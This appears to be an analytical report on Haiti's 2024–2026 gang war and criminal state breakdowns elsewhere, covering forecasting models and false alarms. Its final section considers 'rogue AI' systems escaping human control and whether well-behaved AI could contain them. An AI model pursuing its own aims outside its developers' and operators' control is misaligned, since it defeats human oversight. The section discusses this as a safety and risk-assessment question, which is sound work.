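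Displacement figures are easier to interpret. About 195,000 people had fled their homes by mid-2023 and more than 700,000 by October 2024, according to ABC News' *El Salvador's congress approves sending troop contingent to Haiti*. By November 2026 the total had reached 1.5 million, about one Haitian in eight. A further 5.8 million people faced acute hunger, many because gangs controlled food supply routes.

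### What "90 percent of the capital" means

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Criminal Violence in Haiti* estimates that gangs seized 90 percent of Port-au-Prince, compared with the Panel's estimate of 80 percent in August 2023. If the two estimates measure the same thing, the part of the city outside gang control shrank by half.

The estimates may not measure the same thing. The Panel relied on interviews because nobody can survey gang territory street by street. It also included areas of looser influence, so its figure is higher than a count of strongholds alone would be. Estimates also depend on whether the analyst measures land or people, and on where he draws the edge of the city. Much of downtown was nearly empty by 2026. *Inside Erik Prince’s secretive operation taking on Haiti’s gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026) describes hundreds of people crossing it on foot at dawn to reach work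 and returning at dusk. A map of gang territory would include these ruined streets, but they would hardly affect a count of residents living under gang rule.

Claims of recovery are similarly ambiguous. In March 2026 the Panel wrote that security forces had not fully retaken any gang territory. In September the UN said operations had cleared some areas, including parts of downtown. Police may have made progress between the two statements, but both could also be true of the same street if gunmen had left and police had not moved in.

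### Why the Kenyan-led mission fell short

The Security Council authorized 2,500 personnel for the Multinational Security Support mission, and Kenya promised 1,000 of them. The first 400 arrived in June 2024. Other countries, including Guatemala and El Salvador, added small contingents, but the whole mission had fewer than 1,000 people in 2025.

Officials expected the mission to cost about $600 million a year. It depended on voluntary contributions, and by late 2025 its trust fund had pledges of $151.3 million and had received $113.2 million in cash. The United States also paid directly for equipment and a base, so governments spent more than the fund's figures show. Haitian officials asked for a UN peacekeeping force instead, partly because UN members have to pay for peacekeeping, but Russia and China opposed the change.

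Shortages of money and troops explain only part of the failure. *Report highlights challenges Haiti mission faces in battling gang control*, an article from the Nairobi news site The Eastleigh Voice, quotes a report that also blames the failure on exhaustion after months of constant fighting, divisions within the command, and the government's failure to act on warnings. Haitian police and the mission could not move quickly between distant places or hold the ground they entered. More troops would have helped with both of these problems, but not with the government's inaction.

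### Armed drones and a private company

In March 2025 a new unit, which Haitians call the Task Force, began attacking gangs with small drones carrying explosives. It belongs to the prime minister's office and combines police officers and soldiers with foreign contractors from Vectus Global, a company founded by Erik Prince. Prince's earlier firm, Blackwater, became notorious after its guards killed 17 civilians in Baghdad. Paton Walsh and Hu report that the Task Force had carried out more than 2,000 drone strikes by October 2026.

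Prince said that gangs used to destroy a police truck every week and kill the people in it, but that this stopped because drones and aircraft now arrived quickly. He has an interest in saying so, but the Panel agrees that strikes unsettled the gangs and slowed their advance in the capital. He missed a goal that is easier to check. In early 2025 he said he aimed to make it possible within a year to drive from Cap-Haïtien, on the north coast, to the capital. Eighteen months later, gangs still controlled the route with checkpoints.

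Prince's stated strategy is attrition. He argues that removing large numbers of fighters wins wars, and that Americans have focused too much on killing leaders. The Task Force and the other security forces have killed many people. UN News' *SECURITY COUNCIL LIVE* (2026) reports that 1,343 suspected gang members were killed in operations from December 2025 to February 2026. In 2023 the Panel estimated that the gangs in and around the capital had about 3,000 members in total.

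Losses on that scale should have nearly destroyed the gangs, but they did not. The 2023 estimate may have been too low or out of date, and some of the dead were probably not gang members. There is also good evidence that gangs were replacing their losses. The number of children they recruited roughly tripled in 2025, and the Panel found that gangs were recruiting more children because of their losses. In the model by van Elteren and colleagues, police break up an organization only if they remove enough members to leave the rest without partners. Hunger and threats bring in new recruits quickly in Haiti, so police there would probably have to remove a very large number of members.

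The gang leaders largely escaped, and by March 2026 every top leader was still free. They stopped appearing in public and on social media, and moved to Carrefour, where they felt safer. Contacts in the police and government often warned them before an operation, and some leaders received money to leave. They took only their most trusted men with them.

The attacks also changed how gangs earn money. When security forces targeted their checkpoints, gangs set up hidden ones, disguised themselves as policemen, and tightened their control of the offices where Haitians collect money from relatives abroad. Kidnappings rose from 81 in the second quarter of 2026 to 137 in the third.

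### The Gang Suppression Force

On September 30, 2025, the Security Council turned the Kenyan-led mission into a Gang Suppression Force and raised its maximum size from 2,500 to 5,500 personnel, according to Stratfor's *U.N. Security Council Approves Larger Security Force Deployment to Haiti* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Can the New Gang Suppression Force Bring Relief to Haiti?* reports that the new force is allowed to gather intelligence and attack gangs without Haitian participation. Acting alone is a considerable advantage when Haitian officers warn gang leaders of raids. A new UN office supports the force, and a group of countries led by the United States helps direct it.

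The change on the ground took much longer. Six months after the vote, the force had the same contingents as before. Chadian soldiers trained in the United States were to replace the Kenyan police between April and October 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations dates the start of operations to June, but the force did not officially launch until October 8, when its contributing countries were Guatemala, El Salvador, Chad, Mongolia, Jamaica and Sri Lanka (HaitiLibre). In mid-October it had 1,563 personnel, 28 percent of its maximum. That was more than the Kenyan-led mission ever had, but fewer than that mission's original target.

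### How El Salvador entered the war

On October 18, 2026, gang members in Port-au-Prince ambushed and burned an armored vehicle and took the four men inside, Salvadoran aviation technicians serving with the Gang Suppression Force. According to Haitian-Truth's *El Salvador's Troops Are Fighting Haiti's Gangs* (2026), a reposted analysis, El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, who had jailed tens of thousands of suspected gang members at home, first sent 100 special forces soldiers to rescue them. After talking to Haiti's prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, on October 28, he announced a deployment of more than 2,000. The total soon reached about 2,500. The four men were still missing in early December.

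El Salvador had deployed more troops in two weeks than the UN-authorized force had in a year, and crowds in Port-au-Prince cheered them. It moved quickly partly because it skipped the usual preparation, such as training specific to Haiti and agreements on how to avoid firing on allies. On October 31 stray bullets from a fight between Salvadoran soldiers and gangs hit the US embassy. A few days later the senior American diplomat in Haiti wrote to Fils-Aimé that Salvadoran helicopters had nearly killed Chadian soldiers, which El Salvador denied.

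Bukele also asked for targeting information publicly on social media. When somebody posted a video of a house belonging to Wilson Joseph, the leader of 400 Mawozo, Bukele asked for the exact address so that his forces could destroy it. Days later he posted a video of helicopters firing rockets at what he said was the house. Social media users can easily give the wrong address, or a rival's, in response to such requests.

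By late November six main forces were fighting the gangs, not counting vigilantes. *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti* (Carroll, 2026) reproduces a count of them by the *Haitian Times*, a diaspora newspaper. The table combines that count with the mid-October figure for the Gang Suppression Force.

| Force | Approximate size | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|
| Haitian National Police | 10,000 | Haitian government |
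| Protected Areas Surveillance Brigade | 3,000 or more | Haitian government in name, but largely independent |
| Haitian army, re-established in 2017 | 900–1,000 | Haitian government |
| Gang Suppression Force | 1,563 | Its own commander, under a UN mandate |
| Vectus Global, in the Task Force | 200 contractors | Prime minister's office |
| Salvadoran troops | 2,500 | President Bukele |

The Protected Areas Surveillance Brigade began as a corps of park rangers. Human rights advocates accuse some of its members of kidnapping and drug trafficking. El Espectador's *Haití y las cinco fuerzas que enfrentan a las bandas armadas* (2026) counts five forces rather than six and describes poor coordination among them as a main obstacle to regaining control.

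### Downtown, Martissant and Carrefour

By mid-November police and the Task Force had retaken the national stadium in central Port-au-Prince, and Salvadoran soldiers were patrolling around it by the end of the month. On November 19 the police reported killing at least 34 suspected gang members in Martissant, the district on the road south that gangs had attacked in 2021. La Nación's *Bukele celebra que sus tropas les están dando una “lección* (2026) reports that the Gang Suppression Force announced a "new phase" of its own operations. Police and Vectus also attacked the stronghold of the gang leader known as Ti Lapli in Grand Ravine. Local media said police had not entered the area since 2017.

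On December 2 the forces moved on Carrefour, the gang leaders' refuge. Salvadoran troops landed from the sea with Haitian police and coast guards, and took a power plant and the coast guard headquarters, which gangs had held for more than two years (Rodriguez, 2026, *Fuerzas de El Salvador y Haití retoman por vía marítima puntos estratégicos*). Helicopters fired into the district overnight. Fils-Aimé openly listed foreign mercenaries among the forces taking part (AFP, 2026, *Haiti launches new operation into gang-controlled territory*).

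Carrefour matters because it connects the capital to the whole south of the country, and because gangs had used it as a base for attacks on Kenscoff. It will also be harder to run than an empty downtown, because it is one of the most populous parts of the metropolitan area and its gang leader, Christ-Roi Chery, has built what a GI-TOC consultant calls "a very strong system of internal governance". Gangs set fire to the police station during the attack, though police said none of their officers had worked there for more than three years, according to ABC News' *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026).

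On the same day, the Gang Suppression Force said it had arrested 40 suspected gang members in Sarthe, north of the airport, and handed a child to the child protection authorities. The police had announced deaths in Martissant. Suspects captured alive can tell investigators who sold their gang its guns and which politicians protected it, if Haiti's courts can hold them safely.

By December 4 the forces were reopening main roads that gangs had controlled for years, and parts of the capital were quieter. ABC News' *Haitians dare to dream of new life* (2026) describes former residents inspecting their ruined houses downtown, and workers clearing trash and barricades around a large public hospital that had been out of use since gunmen attacked its reopening. These were the most visible gains since the 2024 offensive, and they partly reversed the breakdown. The state could again enter places gangs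 had kept it out of, but only with foreign soldiers and contractors beside it.

Security forces drove gangs out of Bel-Air and La Saline earlier in 2026, but the gangs gradually came back between July and September, UN News reported. In July the UN secretary-general called the security forces' advances fragmented and fragile, according to Le Nouvelliste's *Antonio Guterres reconnaît des « avancées fragmentées et fragiles des forces de sécurité »* (2026). The Salvadorans had not yet arrived, and 2,500 more soldiers may make a difference. But the gangs returned because nobody stayed to keep them out, and the new soldiers are an attacking force.

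### Who is dying

The UN counted 1,408 people killed in the second quarter of 2026, according to HaitiLibre's *At least 1,408 people were killed and 656 injured in Haiti*, and 1,167 in the third. Security operations caused more than half of the third quarter's deaths and injuries. More than 16 percent of the casualties of those operations had no association with gangs, which works out to at least 130 people. The UN also documented 44 executions or attempted executions by police officers, up from 14 in the previous quarter, according to Reuters' *UN says kidnappings in Haiti’s capital rose in third quarter* (2026). Drone strikes killed 87 civilians, including 21 children, between July 2025 and September 2026. The Panel found that gangs used such deaths to strengthen their hold on the neighborhoods where the deaths occurred.

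Many of the dead who did belong to gangs were children. Estimates of the share of gang members under 18 range from 30 to 50 percent. In August 2026, 32 boys aged 14 to 16 died fighting security forces in Gressier, west of Carrefour, after a gang had forced them to join. A police commander told Paton Walsh and Hu that gangs under attack leave their youngest members behind with orders to fight to the end. This is consistent with the Panel's account of leaders escaping with their trusted men. A body count may therefore include many people who had little choice about joining and no say in what the gang did, and it is a poor measure of damage to the organization.

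The gangs have been killing civilians in places the security forces don't protect. In July and August they killed at least 105 people in two attacks on Kenscoff, more than 36 of them in a church courtyard. The Panel had concluded in March that one purpose of attacking Kenscoff was to make security forces leave the areas they had retaken. Gangs have also punished people for helping the state. After a police operation in Croix-des-Bouquets in November 2025, the 400 Mawozo gang murdered 22 residents it suspected of informing.

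Many Haitians accept these risks. Fils-Aimé defended the Salvadoran deployment by saying that the population has a right to live without fear of gangs. The gangs had been massacring people long before the first drone strike. Killings fell by about a sixth between the second and third quarters of 2026, though one quarter doesn't establish a trend. The case for the offensive depends mostly on whether it shortens the war. If the gangs return, as they did to Bel-Air, residents will have suffered both the operation and the reprisals.

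Lessing's theory of conditional repression points to another weakness, which is that a gang leader who faces drone attacks whether he fights or stays quiet has little reason to stop fighting. Prince said the best place for gang members was "in the ground", and Bukele has demanded that they surrender but has publicly offered little in return. The International Crisis Group wants the use of force paired with a plan to persuade gangs to disband, and a political pact of February 2026 promised to re-establish a disarmament commission. But a generous amnesty could bring gang leaders into politics with their money and guns, and many Haitians already suspected that officials had private arrangements with those leaders before the elections.

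### Who will police the recovered areas

Haiti needs police to stay in neighborhoods after soldiers leave, but its force has been shrinking. It had 13,196 officers at the end of 2023 and has about 10,000 active officers for more than 12 million people, according to a recent Crisis Group assessment. In October 2025 the government began a program to recruit 4,000 more. Over 3,200 had graduated by late October 2026, and another 1,200 trainees entered the academy in November. If the 10,000 includes those graduates, the police lost more than 6,000 officers in under three years. To train recruits faster, the academy cut its course from seven months to less than four.

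The new officers will join a police force that is one source of the gangs' ammunition. The Panel found that policemen collect unused rounds and sell them, including to gangs. It also found that gangs had rifle rounds from 2024 that matched batches the Haitian army had recently bought in Brazil. More than 80 percent of the dated rounds of one common type were from 2022 to 2024, so gangs were getting ammunition within a few years of its manufacture. Better supplies for the police and army will also help the gangs unless somebody tracks those supplies.

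Self-defense groups are the most likely substitute where police are absent. Arocha (2026), in *Haiti’s vigilantes rise up against gang violence, but civilians remain vulnerable*, finds that they have temporarily pushed gangs back in some areas, but that gangs respond with brutal reprisals and civilians are no safer overall. Some groups in the capital already take money from large businesses for protection, which is how several gangs once made their money. The Panel fears that these groups won't give up their guns while they can earn money this way.

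The foreign forces can't fill the gap for long. Bukele controls the Salvadoran troops and can withdraw them at any time, the contractors work only while they are paid, and the Gang Suppression Force remains far below its planned size. GI-TOC argues that arrests and raids weaken individual gangs, but the system will recover as long as the money, weapons and political protection behind it survive. The gangs' return to Bel-Air and La Saline is consistent with that view, although a shortage of police could explain it equally well.

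Haiti also has no elected government to make these decisions with much authority. The transitional council's term ended on February 7, 2026, and its powers passed to Fils-Aimé's cabinet until an elected president takes office. Maggi argues that the lack of a government with popular legitimacy has sped up the collapse of security. According to UN News, the authorities indefinitely postponed the December 13 elections in early October, and the UN's top official in Haiti told the Security Council that setting new dates would be unwise without a realistic assessment of whether a vote was possible. In the preceding months, gangs had murdered people who denounced gang leaders' attempts to interfere in the election.

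## What preceded breakdown, and could it have been foreseen

Judging whether anyone could have predicted these breakdowns requires a date for each. The clearest are June 1991, when Colombia's assembly banned extradition; late 2005, when soldiers in Guinea-Bissau escorted men trying to buy back lost cocaine; and February 2024, when Haiti's gangs attacked Port-au-Prince together. The table compares six conditions in the three countries and shows roughly how long before the breakdown an outsider could have noticed each one.

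| Condition | Colombia | Guinea-Bissau | Haiti | Present in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal income large against the state's resources | Partly: traffickers could outbid officials' salaries, but the state kept its army and taxes (7 years) | Yes: one shipment was worth about a year's taxes (visible only in 2006) | Yes: tolls and ransoms replaced patrons' money (2–3 years) | Two, and partly the third |
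| Enforcers working with criminals | Yes: soldiers and police helped MAS (8 years) | Yes: senior officials sold weapons to rebels (7 years) | Yes: a serving policeman led a gang (5 years) | All three |
| Cooperation among criminal groups | Yes: MAS (9 years) | No: foreign traffickers paid the army separately | Yes: the G9 (3½ years) | Two |
| Triggering threat or opening | Threat: Barco revived extradition (22 months) | Opening: an exiled ex-president reportedly needed money (known only later) | Both: a foreign force was coming (5 months) and Henry was abroad (days) | All three |
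| Vacancy at the top | No | Yes: a coup in 2003 removed the elected president (2 years) | Yes: no elected officials remained (13 months) | Two |
| Little outside help for the state | No: the United States gave aid throughout | Yes: foreign troops left in 1999 (6 years) | Yes: UN peacekeepers left in 2017 (6 years) | Two |

Only two conditions, corrupt enforcers and a trigger, were present in all three countries. The trigger, some threat to criminals or opening for them, is almost useless as a warning because troubled countries have one nearly every year, and people recognize the important one only afterward. Corrupt enforcers are a better warning because outsiders could see them at least five years before the breakdown. In Guinea-Bissau, however, the army's protection of traffickers was itself the breakdown, so only the army's earlier smuggling counts as a warning.

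The warning times also depend on the dates chosen. If Colombia's breakdown began when the Supreme Court disabled the extradition treaty in December 1986, its warning times shorten by four and a half years, and Barco's revival of extradition came too late to be a cause. Long warning times also do not necessarily help a forecaster. Someone who saw MAS form in 1981 and predicted every year that traffickers were about to dictate national policy would have been wrong for most of the decade.

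### Italy, Cape Verde and Jamaica

A list of conditions drawn only from countries that broke down can't show which ones matter, because countries that avoided breakdown may have had them too. For example, corruption among officials isn't unique to the countries that broke down. GI-TOC scores the influence of criminals embedded in the state at 7.5 out of 10 in both Malta and Hungary, not far below Guinea-Bissau's 8.5. A fairer test compares each country that broke down with one that faced similar pressure and did not.

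Italy is the natural comparison for Colombia, because the Sicilian mafia also used violence to change government policy. In January 1992 Italy's highest court upheld the convictions of hundreds of mafiosi from a mass trial in Palermo. The mafia murdered a politician who had failed to prevent the ruling, then the prosecutors Falcone in May and Borsellino in July. In 1993 its bombs killed ten people in Florence and Milan and damaged two churches in Rome. Italy's presidency was also vacant when Falcone died, because the president had resigned. Parliament had been trying for ten days to elect a successor, and did so two days after Falcone's death.

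The government sent thousands of soldiers to Sicily and put mafia prisoners in strict isolation. Police arrested Salvatore Riina, the mafia's leader, in January 1993, less than eight months after Falcone's murder. Colombia needed more than four years after Galán's murder to end Escobar's war. Italy's great advantage was that its courts had convicted many of the mafia's leaders before the worst violence began. Mafiosi who expected to die in prison had a strong reason to testify, and a 1991 law offered protection to those who did.

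Italy still made some concessions. In November 1993 Giovanni Conso, the justice minister, let the isolation orders on more than 300 prisoners lapse, and he later said he had hoped to prevent more bombings. Prosecutors spent years trying to prove that officials had helped the mafia put pressure on the government, but in 2023 Italy's highest court cleared the officials they had charged. Conso's decision looks like a small success for violent lobbying. But the isolation law remained in force, and parliament made it permanent in 2002.

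Cape Verde, an island country off West Africa, lies on the same Atlantic cocaine route as Guinea-Bissau. The same independence movement fought Portugal for both countries and then governed both, until Vieira's 1980 coup in Bissau split it. GI-TOC gives foreign criminals the same score, 6.5, in each country. In 2011 Cape Verdean police seized 1.5 tons of cocaine, and a court later convicted members of the network behind the shipment. In 2014 gunmen killed the mother of a police investigator and wounded the prime minister's son, attacks that many people blamed on traffickers. The police kept working, and in 2019 they found 9.5 tons on a ship in the port of Praia, about five times as much as Guinea-Bissau's largest seizure that year.

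Shaw's argument that big seizures can reflect weakening political protection applies here too, so the tonnage alone doesn't prove that Cape Verde's police were better. Soldiers in Bissau repeatedly took drugs or suspects away from the police after seizures, which is stronger evidence of a difference between the two countries. The most likely reason for that difference is that the war of independence, which predated the cocaine trade, was fought on the mainland and left Guinea-Bissau, but not Cape Verde, with a large and politically powerful army. Cape Verde's parties have also handed over power peacefully since 1991. Traffickers in Cape Verde could bribe individual officials, but no group of officers there could sell them the use of the country's airports and coast.

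In Jamaica, as in Haiti, politicians armed gangs to control poor districts at election time, and some gangs then earned enough from drugs that they no longer needed the politicians. In August 2009 the United States requested the extradition of Christopher Coke, who ruled Tivoli Gardens, a district of Kingston in Prime Minister Bruce Golding's own constituency. Golding resisted for nine months before giving way in May 2010. Coke's gunmen then barricaded the district and attacked police stations. Soldiers and police stormed Tivoli Gardens, and at least 69 civilians died. A commission of inquiry later found evidence that members of the security forces had executed some of those civilians. Police caught Coke a month after the assault, and he pleaded guilty in New York.

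Jamaica had an army that could enter the district, while Haiti's was very small. Gunmen from other parts of Jamaica came to help Coke, but the country's gangs did not form a lasting coalition like Viv Ansanm. Golding was also accountable to voters, and he resigned the following year. The operation's benefits are harder to assess. Murders fell by about a third between 2009 and 2011, but by 2017 they were close to their 2009 level.

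These cases suggest that breakdown is more a matter of degree than the definition implies. Golding protected a gang leader from extradition for nine months, which is a mild form of state capture, and Conso made a concession to bombers. Both governments recovered because the state could still make arrests and the concession was temporary, whereas Colombia's was written into the constitution.

Three pairs prove very little about causes. All three countries that avoided breakdown were richer than their counterparts, so wealth explains the results just as well as courts or armies do. A condition that has nothing to do with breakdown could also match the outcome in all three pairs by coincidence. The chance of that is one in eight, assuming an even chance in each pair. With six such conditions, independent of each other, the chance that at least one matches all three pairs is about 55 percent.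 The pairs are more useful for showing that a condition doesn't always lead to breakdown. Italy's presidency was empty and Jamaica's politicians armed gangs, but neither state broke down.

### Do criminals try to conquer the state?

The warning signs a forecaster should watch for depend partly on what criminals want. Lessing (2015) argues in *Logics of Violence in Criminal War* that cartels fight the state only to constrain it, and that a decisive victory would be impossible for them or not worth having. He objects to calling them insurgents just because they weaken the state. Colombia fits this well, since Escobar stopped the bombings when the assembly banned extradition.

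Haiti is a harder test. The gangs drove out Henry, the head of government, held the capital's main courthouse for more than a year, and taxed roads and neighborhoods the police couldn't enter. Taking these from the state was conquest in the ordinary sense, whatever the gangs intended. Chérizier also said they meant to capture government ministers. But when Henry resigned, the gangs didn't install a government of their own. They have since asked for an amnesty, political recognition and allies in office, which suggests they expect somebody else to govern.

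Lessing's claim describes the Haitian gangs' aims fairly well but is a poor guide to how much damage they can do. A gang may take a police station only to keep the police away, but if enough gangs do this, the state loses its capital even though nobody planned to replace the government. An analyst watching for an attempt to seize power would have missed this. The gangs' demands may also change if some are met, so their restraint in 2024 doesn't show that they would refuse to rule.

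Traffickers in Guinea-Bissau already had generals and politicians as partners, and they fought no war against the state. The soldiers who seized power in 2012 acted as an army faction, not on behalf of a cartel. *Criminal Politics* offers a broader framework, in which criminal organizations both collaborate with states and compete with them, and the mix determines the level of violence. Collaboration produces few killings for an outsider to count. One possible exception to Lessing's rule also comes from Guinea-Bissau. Malam Bacai Sanhá Jr., a heroin trafficker, planned to finance a coup and become president, according to American prosecutors. He failed, and as a former president's son he was not a typical trafficker.

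### What the Organized Crime Index can detect

GI-TOC's index is the most systematic attempt to measure the balance between criminals and states. Its criminality score combines the average for fifteen illegal markets with the average for five types of criminal actor. The table gives the overall scores for 2025 and three of the twelve resilience indicators.

| Country | Criminality | Resilience | Judicial system and detention | Law enforcement | Territorial integrity |
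|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 7.82 | 5.46 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Italy | 6.37 | 6.38 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Guinea-Bissau | 4.88 | 2.67 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Cape Verde | 4.08 | 6.54 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Haiti | 6.53 | 2.21 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Jamaica | 5.93 | 5.33 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The two African countries differ by less than a point in criminality but by almost four in resilience, and Haiti and Jamaica differ in much the same way. Illegal guns are at least as serious a problem in Jamaica, which scores 9.0 for arms trafficking against Haiti's 8.5. These comparisons fit the view that breakdown depends on the state's weakness more than on the amount of crime. Colombia and Italy fit it less well, because they differ more in criminality than in resilience.

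All of these scores date from long after the Colombian and Italian bombings, and some measure the consequences of breakdown. Haiti's low score for territorial integrity in 2025 reflects what the gangs had already done. The index began only in 2021, so Haiti is the one case where it could have provided a warning. The 2023 edition scored Haiti at 5.93 for criminality and 2.46 for resilience. The resilience score was very low, but nineteen countries had lower ones, and Haiti's score for arms trafficking did not rise by 1.5 points until the next edition.

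According to GI-TOC's *Gap between criminality and resilience is widening* (2025), 66 of the 193 UN member states combine high criminality with low resilience, up from 57 in 2023. A cutoff of 5.5 on both scales gives the same count of 66. Haiti was one of the 57 in 2023, but none of the other 56 lost most of its capital to gangs in the following year. The 2025 group includes Jamaica and Colombia, though Colombia meets the cutoff by only 0.04 points.

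The group doesn't include Guinea-Bissau, whose criminality score is lower than Germany's 5.35. The score is low largely because it is an average. Guinea-Bissau has an enormous cocaine trade for its size but less of many other crimes, and having almost no mafia-style groups lowers its score further. ENACT (2025) describes a related mistake among skeptics who think Africa has no organized crime because they expect it to look like the Sicilian mafia. The individual scores for cocaine and for criminals embedded in the state do reveal the problem, but the index is of little use as a warning unless the reader already knows which scores to check.

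Small changes in the scores are also hard to interpret. Between 2023 and 2025, Guinea-Bissau's criminality score fell by 0.22 and its resilience score rose by 0.09. GI-TOC published these improvements on November 10, 2025, and army officers overthrew the government sixteen days later. The index measures organized crime and isn't meant to predict coups, but organized crime and coups are hard to separate in Guinea-Bissau.

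The 2025 edition includes GI-TOC's first forecasts, which project criminality four years ahead for 21 countries. GI-TOC chose these countries partly because they seemed likely to reach low criminality and high resilience eventually, so the exercise was not designed to identify countries at risk of a breakdown like Haiti's.

### Forecasting state failure

For most of the time since the Second World War, governments relied on experts to judge which countries were at risk. Their failure to predict major events encouraged researchers to build statistical models, according to USIP. The best known came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of mostly academic researchers funded by the CIA. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to predict civil wars, sudden losses of democracy and collapses of central authority two years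 in advance.

They found 141 such episodes from 1955 to 2003 among countries with more than 500,000 people. A new episode began in only 1.9 percent of about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year). Because the episodes were so rare, they used a method from medicine, matching each of 117 usable cases with three stable countries from the same region and year and looking for differences two years before the episode began.

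They expected to need a complicated model, but four variables worked as well as anything else they tried:

- the type of political regime
- infant mortality
- armed conflict in at least four neighboring countries
- severe state discrimination against a minority

Of the model's four variables, regime type mattered most. The riskiest type was a partial democracy with factionalism, in which rival blocs refuse to compromise and try to take everything when they win. Its odds of instability were about 37 times those of a full autocracy, other things being equal. Adding income, oil or ethnic diversity did not meaningfully improve the model's predictions.

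Goldstone and colleagues started from earlier research on revolutions, which held that a united and competent government can defeat any insurgency and that rebels succeed when the elite is divided. This fits much of what happened in Haiti, where politicians argued for years over who should govern, and in Guinea-Bissau, where the army was divided. Italy's parties were also in serious trouble in 1992, but they still agreed on a president within two days of Falcone's murder. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the measure of factionalism already counts some low-level political violence, so the model might partly be using existing violence to predict more of it. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest, the effect of regime type hardly changed.

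The strictest test simulated an analyst forecasting each year from 1995 to 2004 using only the data available before that year. Of the 21 episodes that followed, 18 fell in the fifth of country-years that the model ranked as riskiest. The 21 included Guinea-Bissau's civil war of 1998 and a Haitian political crisis that began in 1999.

The model would have been much less help with the criminal breakdowns. It makes no forecast for countries already in conflict, and Goldstone and colleagues date a continuous revolutionary war in Colombia from May 1984, so it would have made none for Colombia in 1991. It also would not have counted the cocaine trade's capture of Guinea-Bissau's army as an event, because in 2005 no war began and no institution suddenly collapsed. Haiti in 2024 is the only one of the three that resembles what the model was built to predict.

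Its accuracy has also declined. In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues tested the model over a longer period. They found that it did best in 1995–2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and relatively poorly afterward. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies with fairly low predicted risk, explain only part of the decline. Later models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. A model fitted to past criminal breakdowns would have the same weakness and would be based on far fewer cases.

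### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose 2 in every 100 country-years end in breakdown, and a test is right 80 percent of the time, both when a breakdown is coming and when one isn't. In 1,000 country-years there are 20 breakdowns, and the test catches 16 of them. It also gives a false alarm in 20 percent of the other 980, which is 196. Only 16 of the 212 alarms, or about 7.5 percent, are correct.

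The 2 percent is the base rate, which is how often the event happens whether or not there is a warning sign. Goldstone and colleagues' test gave almost the same result as the example.

| | Alarms | Followed by breakdown or instability | No alarm | Followed by breakdown or instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, 1,000 country-years | 212 | 16 (7.5%) | 788 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Goldstone and colleagues, 1995–2004 | 251 | 18 (7.2%) | 995 | 3 (0.3%) |

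In the matched sample used to build the same model, about 60 percent of alarms were correct, because one case in four was a real onset of instability. The share is much lower in the real world because nearly every country stays stable, not because the model got worse. A claim that some warning sign preceded most known breakdowns is misleading for a similar reason, since it leaves out the years in which the sign was present but no breakdown followed.

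Catching more breakdowns barely improves the odds that an alarm is right. A test that caught all 20 breakdowns but still gave 196 false alarms would be right 9 percent of the time. Cutting the rate of false alarms from 20 percent to 2 percent, while still catching only 16 breakdowns, would raise that to about 45 percent. A second test of the same quality would raise the chance of breakdown after two alarms to about 25 percent, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Most signs of a weak state are not independent, because a government that can't pay its police probably can't pay its judges either.

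The base rate for criminal breakdowns is also uncertain. The 2 percent figure is close to the rate for all political instability, and breakdowns caused by criminals are probably much rarer. If the rate were 2 in 1,000, less than 1 percent of the same test's warnings would be correct.

Such a test can still be useful. In the ten-year trial, Goldstone and colleagues' model narrowed about 125 countries a year to about 25, and most of the trouble occurred in those 25. Whether to act on an alarm depends on what the action costs. If 7.5 percent of alarms are correct and a precaution prevents half of the breakdowns that would otherwise follow, it is worth taking when it costs less than about 4 percent of the damage a breakdown would do. Paying policemen on time or protecting witnesses could easily cost less than that, while sending a foreign army would usually cost more. Hysteresis, the effect that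 van Elteren and colleagues describe, strengthens the case for cheap early measures, because breaking up a criminal organization takes more force than preventing one from forming.

In Haiti, people who knew the country warned of more than general trouble. Nineteen months before the gangs' joint offensive, Crisis Group warned that fighting could cut off the capital, and governments were slow to act. Nobody gave such a specific public warning about Guinea-Bissau before 2005, when hardly anyone outside the country was watching its cocaine trade. But Crisis Group's warning is easy to remember because it came true. To judge how much weight it deserved in 2022, we would need to count the equally serious warnings Crisis Group gave about countries where nothing similar happened.

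## What the cases suggest about warning signs for rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own aims outside the control of its developers, its operators and the law. Nobody has published evidence of a population of such systems surviving on its own, so forecasters can't calculate a base rate as they can for political instability. They have to rely on tests, incidents inside AI companies, and comparisons with other things people have had to contain, such as organized crime.

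### Could well-behaved AI systems police the rest?

States contain crime without eliminating it, largely because their police, courts and armies have more resources than criminals. Some AI researchers expect something similar with AI. If most systems serve people, those systems might contain the few that don't. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, argues that the damage an unaligned system can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today it is poor, isolated and surrounded by stronger countries.

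Barak treats intelligence as a quantity of computing power that people can use for attack, defense or ordinary business. Better AI makes each unit of computing power more useful to both attackers and defenders, so defenders should stay ahead as long as they have sufficiently more computing power than attackers. He accepts that the safe ratio between the two could change and that an unaligned system could still do massive harm. According to *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a related suggestion, that more powerful defensive AI could counter people's misuse of AI.

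This argument depends on how much computing power is available for defense, not just on how much is well behaved. Suppose 94 percent of computing power goes to business, 5 percent to defense and 1 percent to rogue systems. Then 99 percent serves people, but the defenders have only five times as much as the rogue systems. Similarly, nearly all Haitians belonged to no gang, but the police available to fight the gangs barely outnumbered gang members.

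In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) doubts that good systems would win, even if they were powerful. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Attack may be easier than defense, and good systems may lack resources or the trust they need from people to be allowed to act. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, adds that knowing how to build safe AI would not stop somebody else from building dangerous AI.

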